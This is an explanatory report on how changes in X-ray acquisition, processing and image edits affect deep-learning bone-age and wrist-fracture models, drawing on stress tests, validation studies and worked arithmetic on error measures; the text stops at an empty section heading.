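# Robustness of deep-learning medical imaging models to changes in image acquisition

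## What changes when a medical image is acquired differently?

A medical image is a grid of numbers that a machine measures and software then processes. Hospitals use deep-learning models, programs that learn a task from labelled examples, to find disease or take measurements from these images. A model may detect pneumonia on a chest radiograph, grade breast density or estimate the maturity of a child's skeleton. Developers train it on images from particular hospitals, which have their own machines and settings. At another hospital, the same anatomy can produce quite different numbers. Researchers use the term "acquisition shift" for a change in how images are made or processed (exposure, scanner, protocol, software) between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on.

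Estimating bone age is a convenient case for studying the problem because the input is usually a single radiograph of the left hand and the output is a single number.

### Bone age and how radiologists read it

Bone age is skeletal maturity, in months or years, judged from a radiograph of the hand and wrist. Paediatricians order the examination when a child seems to be reaching puberty too early or too late, or is unusually short or tall. Orthopaedic surgeons use it to time operations on legs of unequal length. Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond chronological age* that, of 1,516 such examinations at the university hospital in Dresden, 1,179 were for genetic or hormonal questions, 185 for children with cancer and 152 for orthopaedic questions.

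Doctors want to know how far a child's bone age is from their actual age. Tewattanarat, Chaisiwamongkol and colleagues (2026), in *Bone age assessment*, set the limit of the normal range at two standard deviations. In studies of bone-age software, an error counts as clinically significant if it moves a child across such a limit, for example from normal to delayed.

Most readers use the Greulich-Pyle atlas, which is based on hand radiographs of about 1,000 white children of middle or high social class, taken in Cleveland, Ohio, from 1931 to 1942. The atlas has 31 standard images for boys and 27 for girls, according to *Evaluation of Bone Age in Children*. The reader picks the standard nearest the child's age, compares the child's radiograph with it and the neighbouring standards, and then checks the hand bone by bone. The Tanner-Whitehouse method is slower. In its third version, the reader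 scores 13 bones separately against reference pictures and converts the total into an age.

Experts disagree about bone age, and any software error should be judged against the size of that disagreement. Tewattanarat and colleagues had twelve specialists in Khon Kaen, Thailand, read 1,725 radiographs in groups of three. Two readers' estimates for the same hand differed by about 6.6 months on average, whichever method they used. With the atlas, 95% of the differences between radiologists' and endocrinologists' estimates were within roughly 16 months in either direction. Three readers estimated one girl's bone age at 8 years 10 months, 10 years, and 11 years. Everyday disagreement may well be wider, because the readers had attended a joint tutorial and the study excluded poor images and children with known skeletal syndromes.

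*Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) defines true bone age as the average rating that very many experts would give with the atlas. Single ratings scattered around such an average with a standard deviation of 0.58 years in one study of 12 raters, and 0.68 years among the six ratings behind each test image in a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Averaging six ratings reduces this scatter to about 0.3 years.

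### From the X-ray tube to the model's input

Two settings govern the X-ray beam. Tube voltage, in kilovolts (kVp), determines how energetic the X-rays are. At a higher voltage, more of them pass through bone, which reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue. Tube current multiplied by exposure time, in milliampere-seconds (mAs), determines the number of X-rays, and fewer X-rays make a noisier image. For children's hands, the hospital in Khon Kaen typically used 45–50 kVp and 2–3 mAs, while the one in Dresden used 55 kVp and 0.82 mAs. Voltage can vary much more than this between facilities. *The Establishment of National Diagnostic Reference Levels for Pediatric Chest X‐Ray Examinations* (2026) reports average voltages from 80 to 120 kVp at different Ethiopian facilities for the same chest examination in children aged five to nine.

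Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic image quality evaluation in digital radiography using for‐processing and for‐presentation images*, measured the effects of tube voltage and exposure on images of a phantom, a test object made of plastic, copper and aluminium. As they raised the voltage from 60 to 120 kVp, the contrast-to-noise ratio of an aluminium square fell from about 11 to 8 in the unprocessed image. As they raised the exposure from 0.18 to 3.5 times the automatic setting, the same ratio rose from 4.2 to 11.7.

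Overexposure made film images dark. Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita (2026) explain in *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters* that a digital detector can receive far more radiation than film could and still produce an image of normal darkness. Changing the exposure on a modern system therefore affects the image's grain more than its brightness. Manufacturers display an exposure index because staff can no longer judge exposure by eye. However, in a standard test at 70 kVp with automatic exposure, the index ranged from 201 to 285 across nine GE and Philips machines.

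The detector turns the X-rays into a grid of values, and its design affects sharpness and noise. The machine then corrects for defective detector elements and uneven sensitivity. The resulting image is labeled "for processing" under DICOM (2022), the international standard for medical image files. Its range of values is so wide that it looks flat to the human eye, so the manufacturer's software turns it into a second version, "for presentation", which radiologists read.

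Most of the hidden variation enters during image processing. The software applies a tone curve, which assigns a shade of grey to each measured value, and usually enhances edges. A simple method blurs a copy of the image, subtracts it from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds that detail back with extra weight. Because noise is also fine detail, this can make the image grainier, as *Evaluation of image quality in pediatric portable chest radiographs* (2025) shows on the chest of a two-day-old infant. The DICOM standard does not specify this processing, on the grounds that detectors and algorithms are too diverse to standardise, and leaves manufacturers to record the details in private fields.

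Another of the 2024 phantom experiments shows how much processing can affect sharpness. Using one machine, Tsalafoutas and colleagues kept the phantom, the 80 kVp beam and the automatic exposure setting the same and changed only the examination preset, switching between abdomen, chest, ribs, pelvis, hip, spine and skull. Measured sharpness ranged from 1.28 to 4.60 line pairs per millimetre in the processed images, a factor of 3.6, but stayed between 1.40 and 1.45 in the raw versions of the same exposures. The phantom was a block of plastic and metal, and the software may act less drastically on the anatomy it was designed for.

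Images also differ between hospitals. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mammography each manufacturer has proprietary software, several versions are in use at once, updates change the settings, and some suppliers adjust the look of the image to local taste. A hospital's archive can therefore hold several styles of image from the same machine. Hand radiographs vary in the same way. Martin and colleagues, who include the maker of BoneXpert, describe how this bone-age software computes a sharpness score, which averages 5 to 6.5 for images on film. In the RSNA collection of 14,036 hands, 80 images scored above 13, which Martin and colleagues attribute to excessive edge enhancement.

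The next step is to apply the display window, because a detector commonly distinguishes 4,096 levels or more, while a screen or an ordinary picture file often has 256. DICOM (2024) defines a window by its centre and width: values below the window become black, values above it become white, and values inside it are spread evenly over the greys. With a centre of 0 and a width of 100, everything at or below −50 becomes 0 and everything above 49 becomes 255. The file may instead specify an S-shaped curve that imitates film. Viewing software without that curve may apply a straight ramp with the same centre and width, which is an acceptable substitute for display under DICOM (2026). The ramp is probably adequate for a radiologist, but a pixel at the top edge of the window becomes 255 on the ramp and about 225 on the curve, so two programs can extract different numbers from the same file.

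The last changes come from export and resizing. For *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method* (2025), researchers in Johannesburg stored hand radiographs from Shimadzu and Philips machines at three hospitals as JPEG files and analysed them at "unknown resolution". JPEG compression discards some fine detail, and the conversion usually fixes the window permanently. In *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment* (2017), an early bone-age project, Lee, Tajmir and colleagues found that some exported radiographs had white bones on black and others black bones on white, with sizes from a few hundred to a few thousand pixels. They made all backgrounds black and scaled every image to a height of 512 pixels. In an image originally 2,048 pixels tall, this scaling shrinks a four-pixel gap, such as a nearly closed growth plate, to one pixel.

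In computed tomography (CT), the radiation dose controls noise, the slice thickness controls how much tissue each pixel averages, and the reconstruction kernel, a filter the scanner applies when it computes the slices, trades sharpness against noise. CT values have a physical scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, but values in low-dose lung scans can fall below −1,000, and sharp kernels can push values below −4,000. Clipping these values to a 12-bit range can disrupt later analysis (DICOM, 2026). In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the strength of the magnet and the sequence, which is the timed pattern of radio pulses, determine which tissues look bright. Conventional MRI has no physical scale like CT's, so the same tissue can have quite different values on two scanners.

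### Brightness, contrast and gamma as arithmetic

The simplest of these changes fit one formula. If x is a pixel's old value and x' its new one, then

x' = ax + b

where a changes the contrast and b the brightness. An 8-bit image has room only for values from 0 to 255, so the software clips: any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 255 becomes 255. The display window is a case of the same formula, with a equal to 255/(w − 1) for a window of width w, so that halving the width roughly doubles the contrast. Swapping black and white is another case, with a = −1 and b = 255.

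A gamma change follows a power law instead:

x' = 255 × (x/255)^γ

It leaves pure black and pure white alone and moves the greys between them. An exponent γ below 1 brightens them and one above 1 darkens them. Take three pixels with values 50, 120 and 220, which might come from soft tissue, thin bone and dense bone:

| Original | 1.2x + 20 | After clipping | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
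| 50 | 80 | 80 | 113 | 10 |
| 120 | 164 | 164 | 175 | 56 |
| 220 | 284 | 255 | 237 | 190 |

Anyone who knows a and b can recover the first two pixels from the linear version by subtracting 20 and dividing by 1.2. The third cannot be recovered because every original value from 196 upward has become 255, so any structure within the densest bone is now uniformly white. The gamma change clips nothing, but it changes the relative sizes of the differences between pixels. The steps from 50 to 120 and from 120 to 220 were 70 and 100 in the original, and at gamma 0.5 both are 62.

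In a stress test, researchers apply such formulas to images in controlled steps and measure how much the model's output, such as a bone-age estimate, changes. The formulas imitate a different window or tone curve fairly well. They imitate a different exposure less well, because on digital equipment a change in exposure mostly changes the amount of noise.

### What a convolutional network learns

The usual model for such images is a convolutional neural network, which slides filters, or small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges, corners and blobs. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so they respond to larger structures, such as the cap of bone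 at the end of a finger segment. The last layer uses these results to compute the model's answer. Many bone-age models also take the child's sex as an input because girls mature earlier. RSNA lists the radiograph and sex as the two inputs to the 16Bit model, a winner of its 2017 challenge.

A training program sets the network's weights by comparing the network's output for each image with the image's label and adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. Lee and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs and continued training it on hand radiographs, using the bone ages in radiologists' reports as labels. They had 8,325 labelled images and trained on 70% of them.

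The network can learn any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label, including patterns unrelated to anatomy, and its weights fit the range of brightness, sharpness and noise in the training images. In the example above, an edge filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour gives 70 for the values 50 and 120. After the linear change it gives 84, because the added brightness cancels out but the extra contrast does not. Developers often normalise images to a common range beforehand, which removes simple differences like this but cannot restore clipped values.

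### How researchers measure a model's errors

For a numerical answer such as bone age, the usual measure is the mean absolute difference (MAD), which some papers call mean absolute error. It is the average size of the gap between the predicted value ŷ and the reference value y over N images, ignoring its sign:

MAD = (1/N) × Σ |ŷ − y|

Averaging the differences with their signs shows whether the software or the readers give higher ages overall, but it can hide large individual differences. In the Dresden study, the radiologists' bone ages exceeded those of a commercial program by only 2.3 months on average, because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled, while the MAD was 6.4 months. Some papers instead give the root-mean-square error, which squares the differences before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. Both the MAD and the root-mean-square error include the human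 reader's error as well as the software's. Martin and colleagues found a root-mean-square difference of 0.62 years between BoneXpert and single readers, and estimated that the software contributed 0.33 years and the readers 0.52. These contributions combine to 0.62 years, rather than their sum of 0.85, because independent errors add as squares.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chest radiograph shows pneumonia, a model produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold at which the score counts as positive. This threshold, called the operating point, determines the sensitivity (the share of sick patients who score positive) and the specificity (the share of healthy patients who score negative). If three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of two in three and a specificity of three in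 four. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches the third sick patient without changing the specificity.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The seven patients form twelve pairs of one sick and one healthy person, and the sick person scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

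### Other reasons why new images differ

A new scanner is only one reason a model may be given unfamiliar data. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues created three kinds of change from one Spanish collection of chest radiographs taken on two scanners. Altering the share of images from the Philips scanner, originally 42%, gave an acquisition shift. Raising the proportion of patients with pneumonia from 4% to 20% gave a prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is among the patients imaged, while images of patients with and without the disease look the same as before. Cutting the share of women from 51% to 25% changed the patient population.

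An input can also be entirely wrong, such as a radiograph of a foot sent to a bone-age model. An ordinary network will still return an age. BoneXpert examines each bone separately and reports "hand not found" if fewer than eight pass its checks. This happened with 59 of the RSNA images, mostly because of abnormal bones, a wrong pose or poor quality. An image that differs from the training data enough to make the output unreliable is called out-of-distribution (OOD). A foot is an extreme example, but a correctly positioned hand with an unfamiliar tone curve may also be OOD.

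The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Adjusting a model's output for a higher disease rate helps if the disease rate has changed, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can make the model perform much worse if the scanner has changed instead. The two can be hard to tell apart because either can raise or lower the model's scores. They can also occur together. Goldring and colleagues point out that a thicker breast needs a longer exposure and more energetic X-rays, which lower the contrast between tissues, so a clinic whose patients have larger breasts will produce different-looking mammograms on an identical machine.

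## How much do brightness, contrast and rotation change a bone-age estimate?

In a stress test, researchers alter images whose correct answers they already have. The child and the hand stay the same, so any change in the estimate comes from the alteration. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Deep Learning Bone Age Algorithm to Clinical Image Variation* (2024), Samantha Santomartino, Kristin Putman and colleagues at the University of Maryland reported a detailed test of this kind on the 16Bit model, which won RSNA's 2017 competition.

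### The 16Bit model

Two radiology trainees in Toronto, Mark Cicero and Alexander Bilbily, built the model for the competition. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018) reports that entrants received 12,611 hand radiographs for training, 1,425 for validation (checking a model during development) and 200 for the final test. The images came from children's hospitals at Stanford and in Colorado. Forty-eight users uploaded 105 submissions, and the best five had MADs between 4.2 and 4.5 months. RSNA reports that Cicero and Bilbily then founded the company 16Bit, which arranged to distribute the model to hundreds of US hospitals, free for research.

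The blog eehoeskrap reposted the winners' account of their design. The original radiographs measured about 2,000 by 1,500 pixels. Cicero and Bilbily tried several smaller sizes and chose 500 by 500 to balance fine detail against the memory of their graphics cards. Inception V3, a standard convolutional network from Google, turned each image into 100,384 numbers. A small second branch turned the child's sex, coded as 0 or 1, into 32 more. Two further layers combined these numbers into an age in months. For the competition, they ran their five best networks on ten randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each radiograph and averaged the 50 estimates.

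During training, they also altered the images at random (augmentation). They rotated each hand by up to 20 degrees, moved and zoomed it by up to 20%, and sometimes mirrored it. They chose these ranges using their judgment as radiologists of what varies in practice. Without augmentation, an early version that used smaller images had errors of 8 to 9 months. They did not vary brightness or contrast, but the training images already contained some variation. Kalinin (2017), in *RSNA 2017 Pediatric Bone Age Challenge*, a set of slides by another entrant, lists rotated hands, very light or dark areas and poor contrast among these images, and notes that the winners did no preprocessing to correct them.

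The winning model had a MAD of 4.3 months, but its errors in later studies are closer to 7 months. Much of the gap is probably due to better reference ages in the final test, where several radiologists had rated each of the 200 images. On images held back from the training collection, Cicero and Bilbily's best single networks had a MAD of about 6.0 months.

### A good result on images from elsewhere

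In *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, the Maryland group (Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues, 2023) began with a conventional check. They ran the model on 1,425 validation images from the RSNA competition and 1,202 radiographs from the Digital Hand Atlas, a public collection of children's hands that had not been used to develop the model. The MAD was 6.8 months on the RSNA images and 6.9 months on the atlas, which is about as much as radiologists differ from one another.

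By this measure, the model's performance carried over almost perfectly to new hospitals, but 194 of its 1,202 estimates for the atlas, or 16%, were clinically significant errors. The average error can be small while a fairly high proportion of classifications change, because many children are close to a limit of the normal range. For example, the normal range for a ten-year-old might extend 20 months either side of the child's actual age. If the radiologist's bone age is 18 months ahead and the model's is 22 months ahead, a four-month error changes the classification from normal to advanced. A 15-month error would not change the classification of a child of exactly average maturity. Beheshtian and colleagues also found larger errors for girls than for boys on the RSNA images, a difference that the overall average does not show.

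### The same hands with altered pixels

In December 2021, Santomartino and colleagues took these two collections and made altered copies of every image. There were seven kinds of alteration: rotation, flipping, brightness, contrast, inversion of black and white, a change of resolution, and the addition of a laterality marker, the letter that radiographers place in the picture to show which hand it is. 16Bit gave the researchers a direct connection to its software so that they could process the images in bulk, as RSNA records. They then compared the model's errors on the altered and the original images. They could count clinically significant errors only for the atlas, because the RSNA collection does not include the children's actual ages. (They also uploaded images that were not hand radiographs, to find out whether the software would reject them.)

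Most of the alterations made the model worse. *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a trade-press summary of the paper, reports that 15 of 21 alterations significantly increased the MAD and none significantly reduced it. For the atlas, 19 of 33 alterations significantly changed the share of clinically significant errors.

An early version of the work was presented at RSNA's meeting in November 2022. According to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), rotating the images by 180 degrees raised the MAD from 6.9 to 45.2 months and lowered the average predicted age from 135.2 to 97.8 months.

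These numbers also show the direction of the errors. The average reference age in the atlas was 135.3 months, so the model's estimates for the upside-down hands were 37.5 months too low on average. If U is the part of the MAD that comes from estimates that were too low and O the part from estimates that were too high, then

U + O = 45.2 and U − O = 37.5

which gives U ≈ 41.4 and O ≈ 3.9. More than nine-tenths of the total error was therefore underestimation. A clinic that received such estimates would find delayed development in many children who did not have it.

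An average error of 45 months is close to what one would get without looking at the image. The children's ages in the atlas have a standard deviation of 60 months. If their bone ages are spread about as widely, answering "135 months" for every child would give a MAD of roughly 50 months. AuntMinnie reports that clinically significant errors rose by 30%. If that means 30 percentage points, which fits the size of the errors better than a relative increase, the model would have misclassified nearly half of the children.

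Rotating an image by 180 degrees moves its pixels without changing their grey values. A radiologist would turn the image upright and read it as usual, but the network has no step that does this. Training fitted its filters to fingers that point upwards, rotated by at most 20 degrees, so a filter that responds to the cap of bone above a growth plate may respond weakly when the cap is below it.

Changes in brightness can do a different kind of damage through clipping, which replaces values above 255 with 255. If an open growth plate has a grey value of 130 and the bone beside it has a value of 200, adding 80 to every pixel gives 210 and, after clipping, 255, so the difference shrinks from 70 to 45. Adding 130 makes both 255, so the growth plate disappears and the bone looks fused, as it would in an older child. A smaller increase that clips nothing preserves the difference, and a well-trained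 network should be able to cope with it.

Reports of the effects of contrast and markers differ somewhat. *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models* reports that mirroring, changes in contrast and an added "L" made no difference to the MAD on the RSNA images but raised it on the atlas. The abstract of the 2024 paper lists contrast among the alterations that mattered in both collections, and the 2022 presentation found no significant effect of markers at all. Some of the disagreement may come from how the results were grouped, since a strong change in contrast can raise the error while a weak one does not. The effect of mirroring on the atlas is surprising because Cicero and Bilbily had mirrored images at random both in training and in producing their competition answers, which should have made their model almost insensitive to it. Either the version that 16Bit offered in 2021 worked differently,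 or training on mirrored RSNA images did not fully carry over to mirrored atlas images.

### What the figure of 57% means

Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* incorrectly reported that the altered images led to clinically significant errors in 57% of the model's interpretations. The 57% is the share of alterations (19 of 33) under which the rate of such errors differed significantly from the original rate of 16%, not the share of children whose classification was wrong.

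The difference is large because a small change can be statistically significant when the test includes more than a thousand images. Imagine that a slightly brighter copy of the atlas turned 30 correct classifications into errors and 12 errors into correct classifications. Clinically significant errors would rise from 194 to 212 of the 1,202 images, or from 16.1% to 17.6%. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare paired yes-or-no results, gives

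(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Few clinics would notice such a change. The count of 19 shows that the model's classifications depend on how the image looks, and the size of the problem has to come from the errors themselves, as in the case of the upside-down hands.

### Why the external test gave no warning

The stress test used the same atlas images on which the model had done well. An external test set varies only as much as the hospitals that supplied it. The atlas is a tidy collection of properly positioned hands, all oriented the same way, and RSNA (2025) describes its validation set as curated for quality too. A model can therefore get the same MAD on both collections while depending heavily on features they share, such as upright fingers, white bones on a black background and a certain range of greys.

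Good external results are still useful to a hospital because they make it unlikely that the model relies on a peculiarity of the Stanford or Colorado images that is absent from the atlas. They do not show how the model performs on kinds of images that neither collection contains, and the 16Bit model often performed worse on such images.

### How realistic were the alterations?

When Santomartino presented the work in 2022, a representative of 16Bit asked how often such changes occur in practice and whether they matter clinically. Santomartino granted that some were extreme but replied that rotated or oversaturated images are not unusual, and that milder changes had also affected both the MAD and the clinical classification, as AuntMinnie reports. This reply is reasonable, although "milder" covers a wide range. The 180-degree result should count for little in an estimate of everyday error,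 because a radiographer or a simple orientation check would catch most upside-down hands. The results for moderate changes in brightness and contrast should count for more, because nobody may notice the change and the model still returns a plausible age.

According to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a related limitation is that the researchers only spot-checked the quality of their altered images. A clinic would normally discard an unreadable radiograph, so some of the errors come from images that would not have been used to estimate bone age.

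Editing pixels also reproduces the effects of real exposure changes only imperfectly. The stress test changed brightness and contrast, as a different display window would, but did not add noise or edge enhancement. It therefore probably exaggerates some dangers (upside-down and inverted images) and omits others that may be more common. It does not measure the error rate at any actual hospital, and its results cannot simply be scaled to estimate that rate.

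These results come from one 2017 model. RSNA notes that the version tested is no longer publicly available, that 16Bit moved to a paid product, and that other designs may behave differently. The results therefore don't directly measure how software on sale in 2026 performs. But one example is enough to show that a model can do equally well on two tidy collections of images and still fail on altered copies of them.

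### A newer model trained on altered images

*Bone Age Prediction under Stress* (Faghani and Erickson, 2024) is a commentary on the stress test, published in the same issue of the journal. Faghani and Erickson also helped build a model meant to do better, described in *Iterations on a Classic* (Horst, Erickson and Faghani, 2024). The team trained it on the same 12,611 RSNA images but altered them more heavily than Cicero and Bilbily had. Besides rotating, moving, scaling and flipping the hands, they added random noise and applied a "histogram shift", which randomly changes the tone curve so that the same bone comes out lighter or darker.

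They then applied the same alterations to the 1,425 validation images, in what they called a computational stress test. The MAD was 5.6 months. The 16Bit model's MAD was 6.8 months on unaltered copies of those images, so this is an improvement under harder conditions.

It is weaker evidence of robustness than it may appear, because the test reused the alterations from training. The model had practised on random rotations and tone changes of exactly this kind, and Horst and colleagues then measured its skill at them. A comparison of what each group varied makes the overlap plain:

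| Alteration | 16Bit training | Maryland stress test | Mayo training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 20° | yes, including 180° | yes |
| Flipping | left to right | yes | yes |
| Moving and scaling | up to 20% | no | yes |
| Brightness, contrast or tone curve | no | yes | yes |
| Noise | no | no | yes |
| Black and white inverted | no | yes | no |
| Added marker | no | yes | no |
| Lower resolution | no | yes | no |

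The three alterations in the bottom rows would have been a fairer test of the Mayo model, and so would images from another hospital, since all of its data came from the RSNA collection. A single average over random alterations also doesn't show which ones increased the error. If most of the alterations were small, the MAD could be 5.6 months despite a few large errors. Horst and colleagues say that a prospective clinical study should confirm the result.

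Changing the type of network may also help. *BAE-ViT*, published in December 2024, describes a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. It combines the child's sex with the image early, whereas the 16Bit design adds it near the end. Its developers report that it has a lower MAD than conventional models and is more robust to degraded images.

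### Bone-age software on ordinary hospital images

Edited images can show that a weakness exists, but finding out how much it matters requires radiographs as hospitals produce them, including poor ones. Many validation studies exclude the poor ones. Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation among patients*, ran a test in São Paulo of the model that placed third in the 2017 competition, but excluded images with poor technique or positioning. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for the company Healthhub, excluded images of non-diagnostic quality from their 560 Korean radiographs in *Retrospective Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Effectiveness of a New Tanner–Whitehouse-Based Bone*. These exclusions make sense for a study of accuracy, but they also remove many of the images that would show the effect of a change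 in acquisition.

Skaf, Fardipour and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range in *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, which evaluates the open-source program Deeplasia. They collected about 1,140 hand radiographs of children with rare conditions from several German hospitals, taken between 2006 and 2024, and added an archive that goes back to 1961, long before digital detectors. Deeplasia consists of three networks trained on the RSNA images. Before estimating an age, it finds the outline of the hand and removes the rest of the picture, including markers, labels and borders.

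The program's MAD was 5.95 months for 950 images of children with hormonal and genetic growth disorders, and 7.13 months for 186 images of children with lysosomal storage diseases, which can deform the bones. For each human reader, Skaf and colleagues compared both that reader and the program with the average of the other readers, and the program was closer every time. In the first group, the program's MAD in these comparisons was between 6.3 and 7.1 months, and the readers' was between 8.4 and 9.7. The readers ranged from medical students to endocrinologists with more than 30 years of experience, so not all of them were specialists.

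Six images had errors above 30 months, and the individual readings are worth a look:

| Diagnosis | Readers' bone ages (months) | Deeplasia |
|---|---|---|
| Precocious puberty | 156, 39 | 155 |
| SHOX deficiency | 198, 104, 192 | 206 |
| Ullrich–Turner syndrome | 192, 138 | 132 |
| Ullrich–Turner syndrome | 204, 168 | 156 |
| Mucopolysaccharidosis I | 90, 96, 72, 66, 66 | 46 |
| Mucopolysaccharidosis II | 140, 138, 156, 120, 108 | 97 |

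Deeplasia's largest "error" was 58 months, but its estimate was within a month of one reader's, and the other reader's 39 months looks like a recording mistake. The SHOX case is similar. The results for the two children with mucopolysaccharidosis are more worrying, because five readers had rated each child and Deeplasia's estimate was below all five ratings. Unusual bones seem a more likely cause of these low estimates than unusual image processing.

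These are good results on varied X-rays, with no failure like the 16Bit model's on upside-down hands. However, Skaf and colleagues broke down the errors only by diagnosis, sex and age group, so the effects of the X-ray machine and the decade the image was taken can't be separated from other factors. No commercial vendor was behind the study, but some of Deeplasia's developers, including Behnam Javanmardi in Bonn, took part in the evaluation.

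Axis Imaging News reports a much larger study of the Rayvolve AI Suite, a commercial package from AZmed, using 258,373 radiographs from 100 centres in 26 countries. The study excluded no images for quality or acquisition protocol and found a bone-age error of about six months. However, at most 1,249 of the radiographs were for bone age or for measuring angles and lengths, since 195,706 were injury examinations and 61,418 were chest images. SimonMed, a US chain of imaging centres and an AZmed customer, supplied data and helped to design, run and analyse the study, and its chief medical officer was the senior author. Axis Imaging News also reports that the software processed every image without a technical failure, but this is a poor sign of robustness because the 16Bit model also returned an age for upside-down hands.

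BoneXpert has by far the longest record in practice. Martin and colleagues, who include its maker, state that hospitals have used it routinely since 2009 and that more than 200 radiology departments were using it by 2022. It gives no estimate when too few bones pass its checks, so its error on the accepted images has to be considered together with how often it rejects an image. In the Dresden study, the average difference between a commercial program and the hospital's radiologists was again about as large as the usual disagreement between readers.

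Models do worse on images from some hospitals. *Automatic bone age assessment*, a Turkish study from 2025, used a modified Inception V3 on images of 500 by 500 pixels, much like the 16Bit design. A model trained on public images and on images from the Bağcılar hospital in Istanbul had a MAD of 7 months on the public test images and 11.5 months on the hospital's own. A second model trained only on Bağcılar images did no better there, with a MAD of 12.7 months. Unfamiliar equipment is an unlikely explanation, since both models had trained on images from that hospital. The gap could come from less consistent reference readings, poorer images or a different mix of patients.

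The same uncertainty affects studies in which local training helps. *digiBONE*, published in March 2026, describes how developers in India continued training an existing bone-age network on radiographs of Indian children. The MAD fell, and the average difference from the clinicians' ratings was only 0.16 months for boys and −0.34 months for girls. The developers attribute the gain to overcoming a shift between the original images and the local ones. But the new training data introduced local machines, children and clinicians' rating habits all at once, so the lower MAD doesn't show how much each contributed.

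Comparing hospitals that use different equipment does not isolate the effect of the equipment either. In the Johannesburg study of BoneXpert, *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method*, one hospital used a different make of machine from the other two, so differences between the hospitals or their patients could explain any difference between the makes. X-raying the same hand on two machines within a few days would be the cleanest experiment, but it would expose a child to extra radiation for research. Processing one raw exposure with several manufacturers' settings would avoid the extra dose and test the step where much of the variation between hospitals arises.

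## Do other imaging models lose accuracy when the equipment or protocol changes?

Studies of other tasks provide evidence that the bone-age research lacks. Researchers have X-rayed a phantom at many settings, measured the same patients with old and new software, and tested models on scanners that contributed no training data. The results vary widely. Simulated dose cuts hardly affected models that read chest radiographs, but a model that stages liver disease became much worse at ranking patients on unfamiliar MRI scanners.

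### Altered radiographs of the wrist

*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (2026) studies a model that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures can be very hard to see. A team at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan further trained an existing convolutional network on 5,286 of the hospital's wrist radiographs and tested it on 640 others, 295 of which showed a fracture. Another program first finds the scaphoid, and the network receives only that region, scaled to 240 by 240 pixels.

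The team made 43 altered versions of the test set. The table shows the strongest form of each main type of alteration, plus a harmless alteration for comparison. The error counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Alteration | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345 normal wrists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Whole radiograph shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
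| Blur | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Local contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
| Noise | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| Different conversion from 12 to 8 bits | 91.9% | 26 | 26 |

Shrinking and blurring the images reduced accuracy the most, by about 20 percentage points each. Most of the extra errors were false alarms, even though both changes remove fine detail and could hide thin fracture lines. In the shrunken images, the network still flagged nearly all the fractures, but it also flagged 155 of the 345 normal wrists.

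Local contrast enhancement had the opposite effect. It divides an image into tiles and stretches the greys within each one, which can make a radiograph easier for a person to read. At the strongest setting, the network missed 136 fractures, nearly half of the total. Even the mildest setting raised the number of missed fractures from 26 to 50, although accuracy fell only to 88.8%. This is arguably the study's most worrying result, because some imaging software may apply such enhancement automatically and nobody looking at the image would think it had become worse.

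Mild versions of the other alterations had little effect. The weakest blur lowered performance by 1.7 points, and the weakest noise and compression lowered it by about one point or less. Moving or stretching the box around the scaphoid lowered it by 1.8 to 5.7 points, and the larger losses came from shifts that cut off part of the bone.

The team also tested whether standard measures of image quality can predict the loss of accuracy. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when the altered pixels match the originals more closely. Across most of the altered images, accuracy rose steadily with this ratio. Contrast enhancement, which the team left out of that analysis, didn't fit this pattern. Accuracy was 72% with the strongest blur, which had a ratio of about 35 decibels, but 82.5% with a moderate contrast enhancement, which had a ratio of only about 21 decibels. A hospital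 therefore can't judge the risk from how much the pixels have changed.

### Chest and spine radiographs

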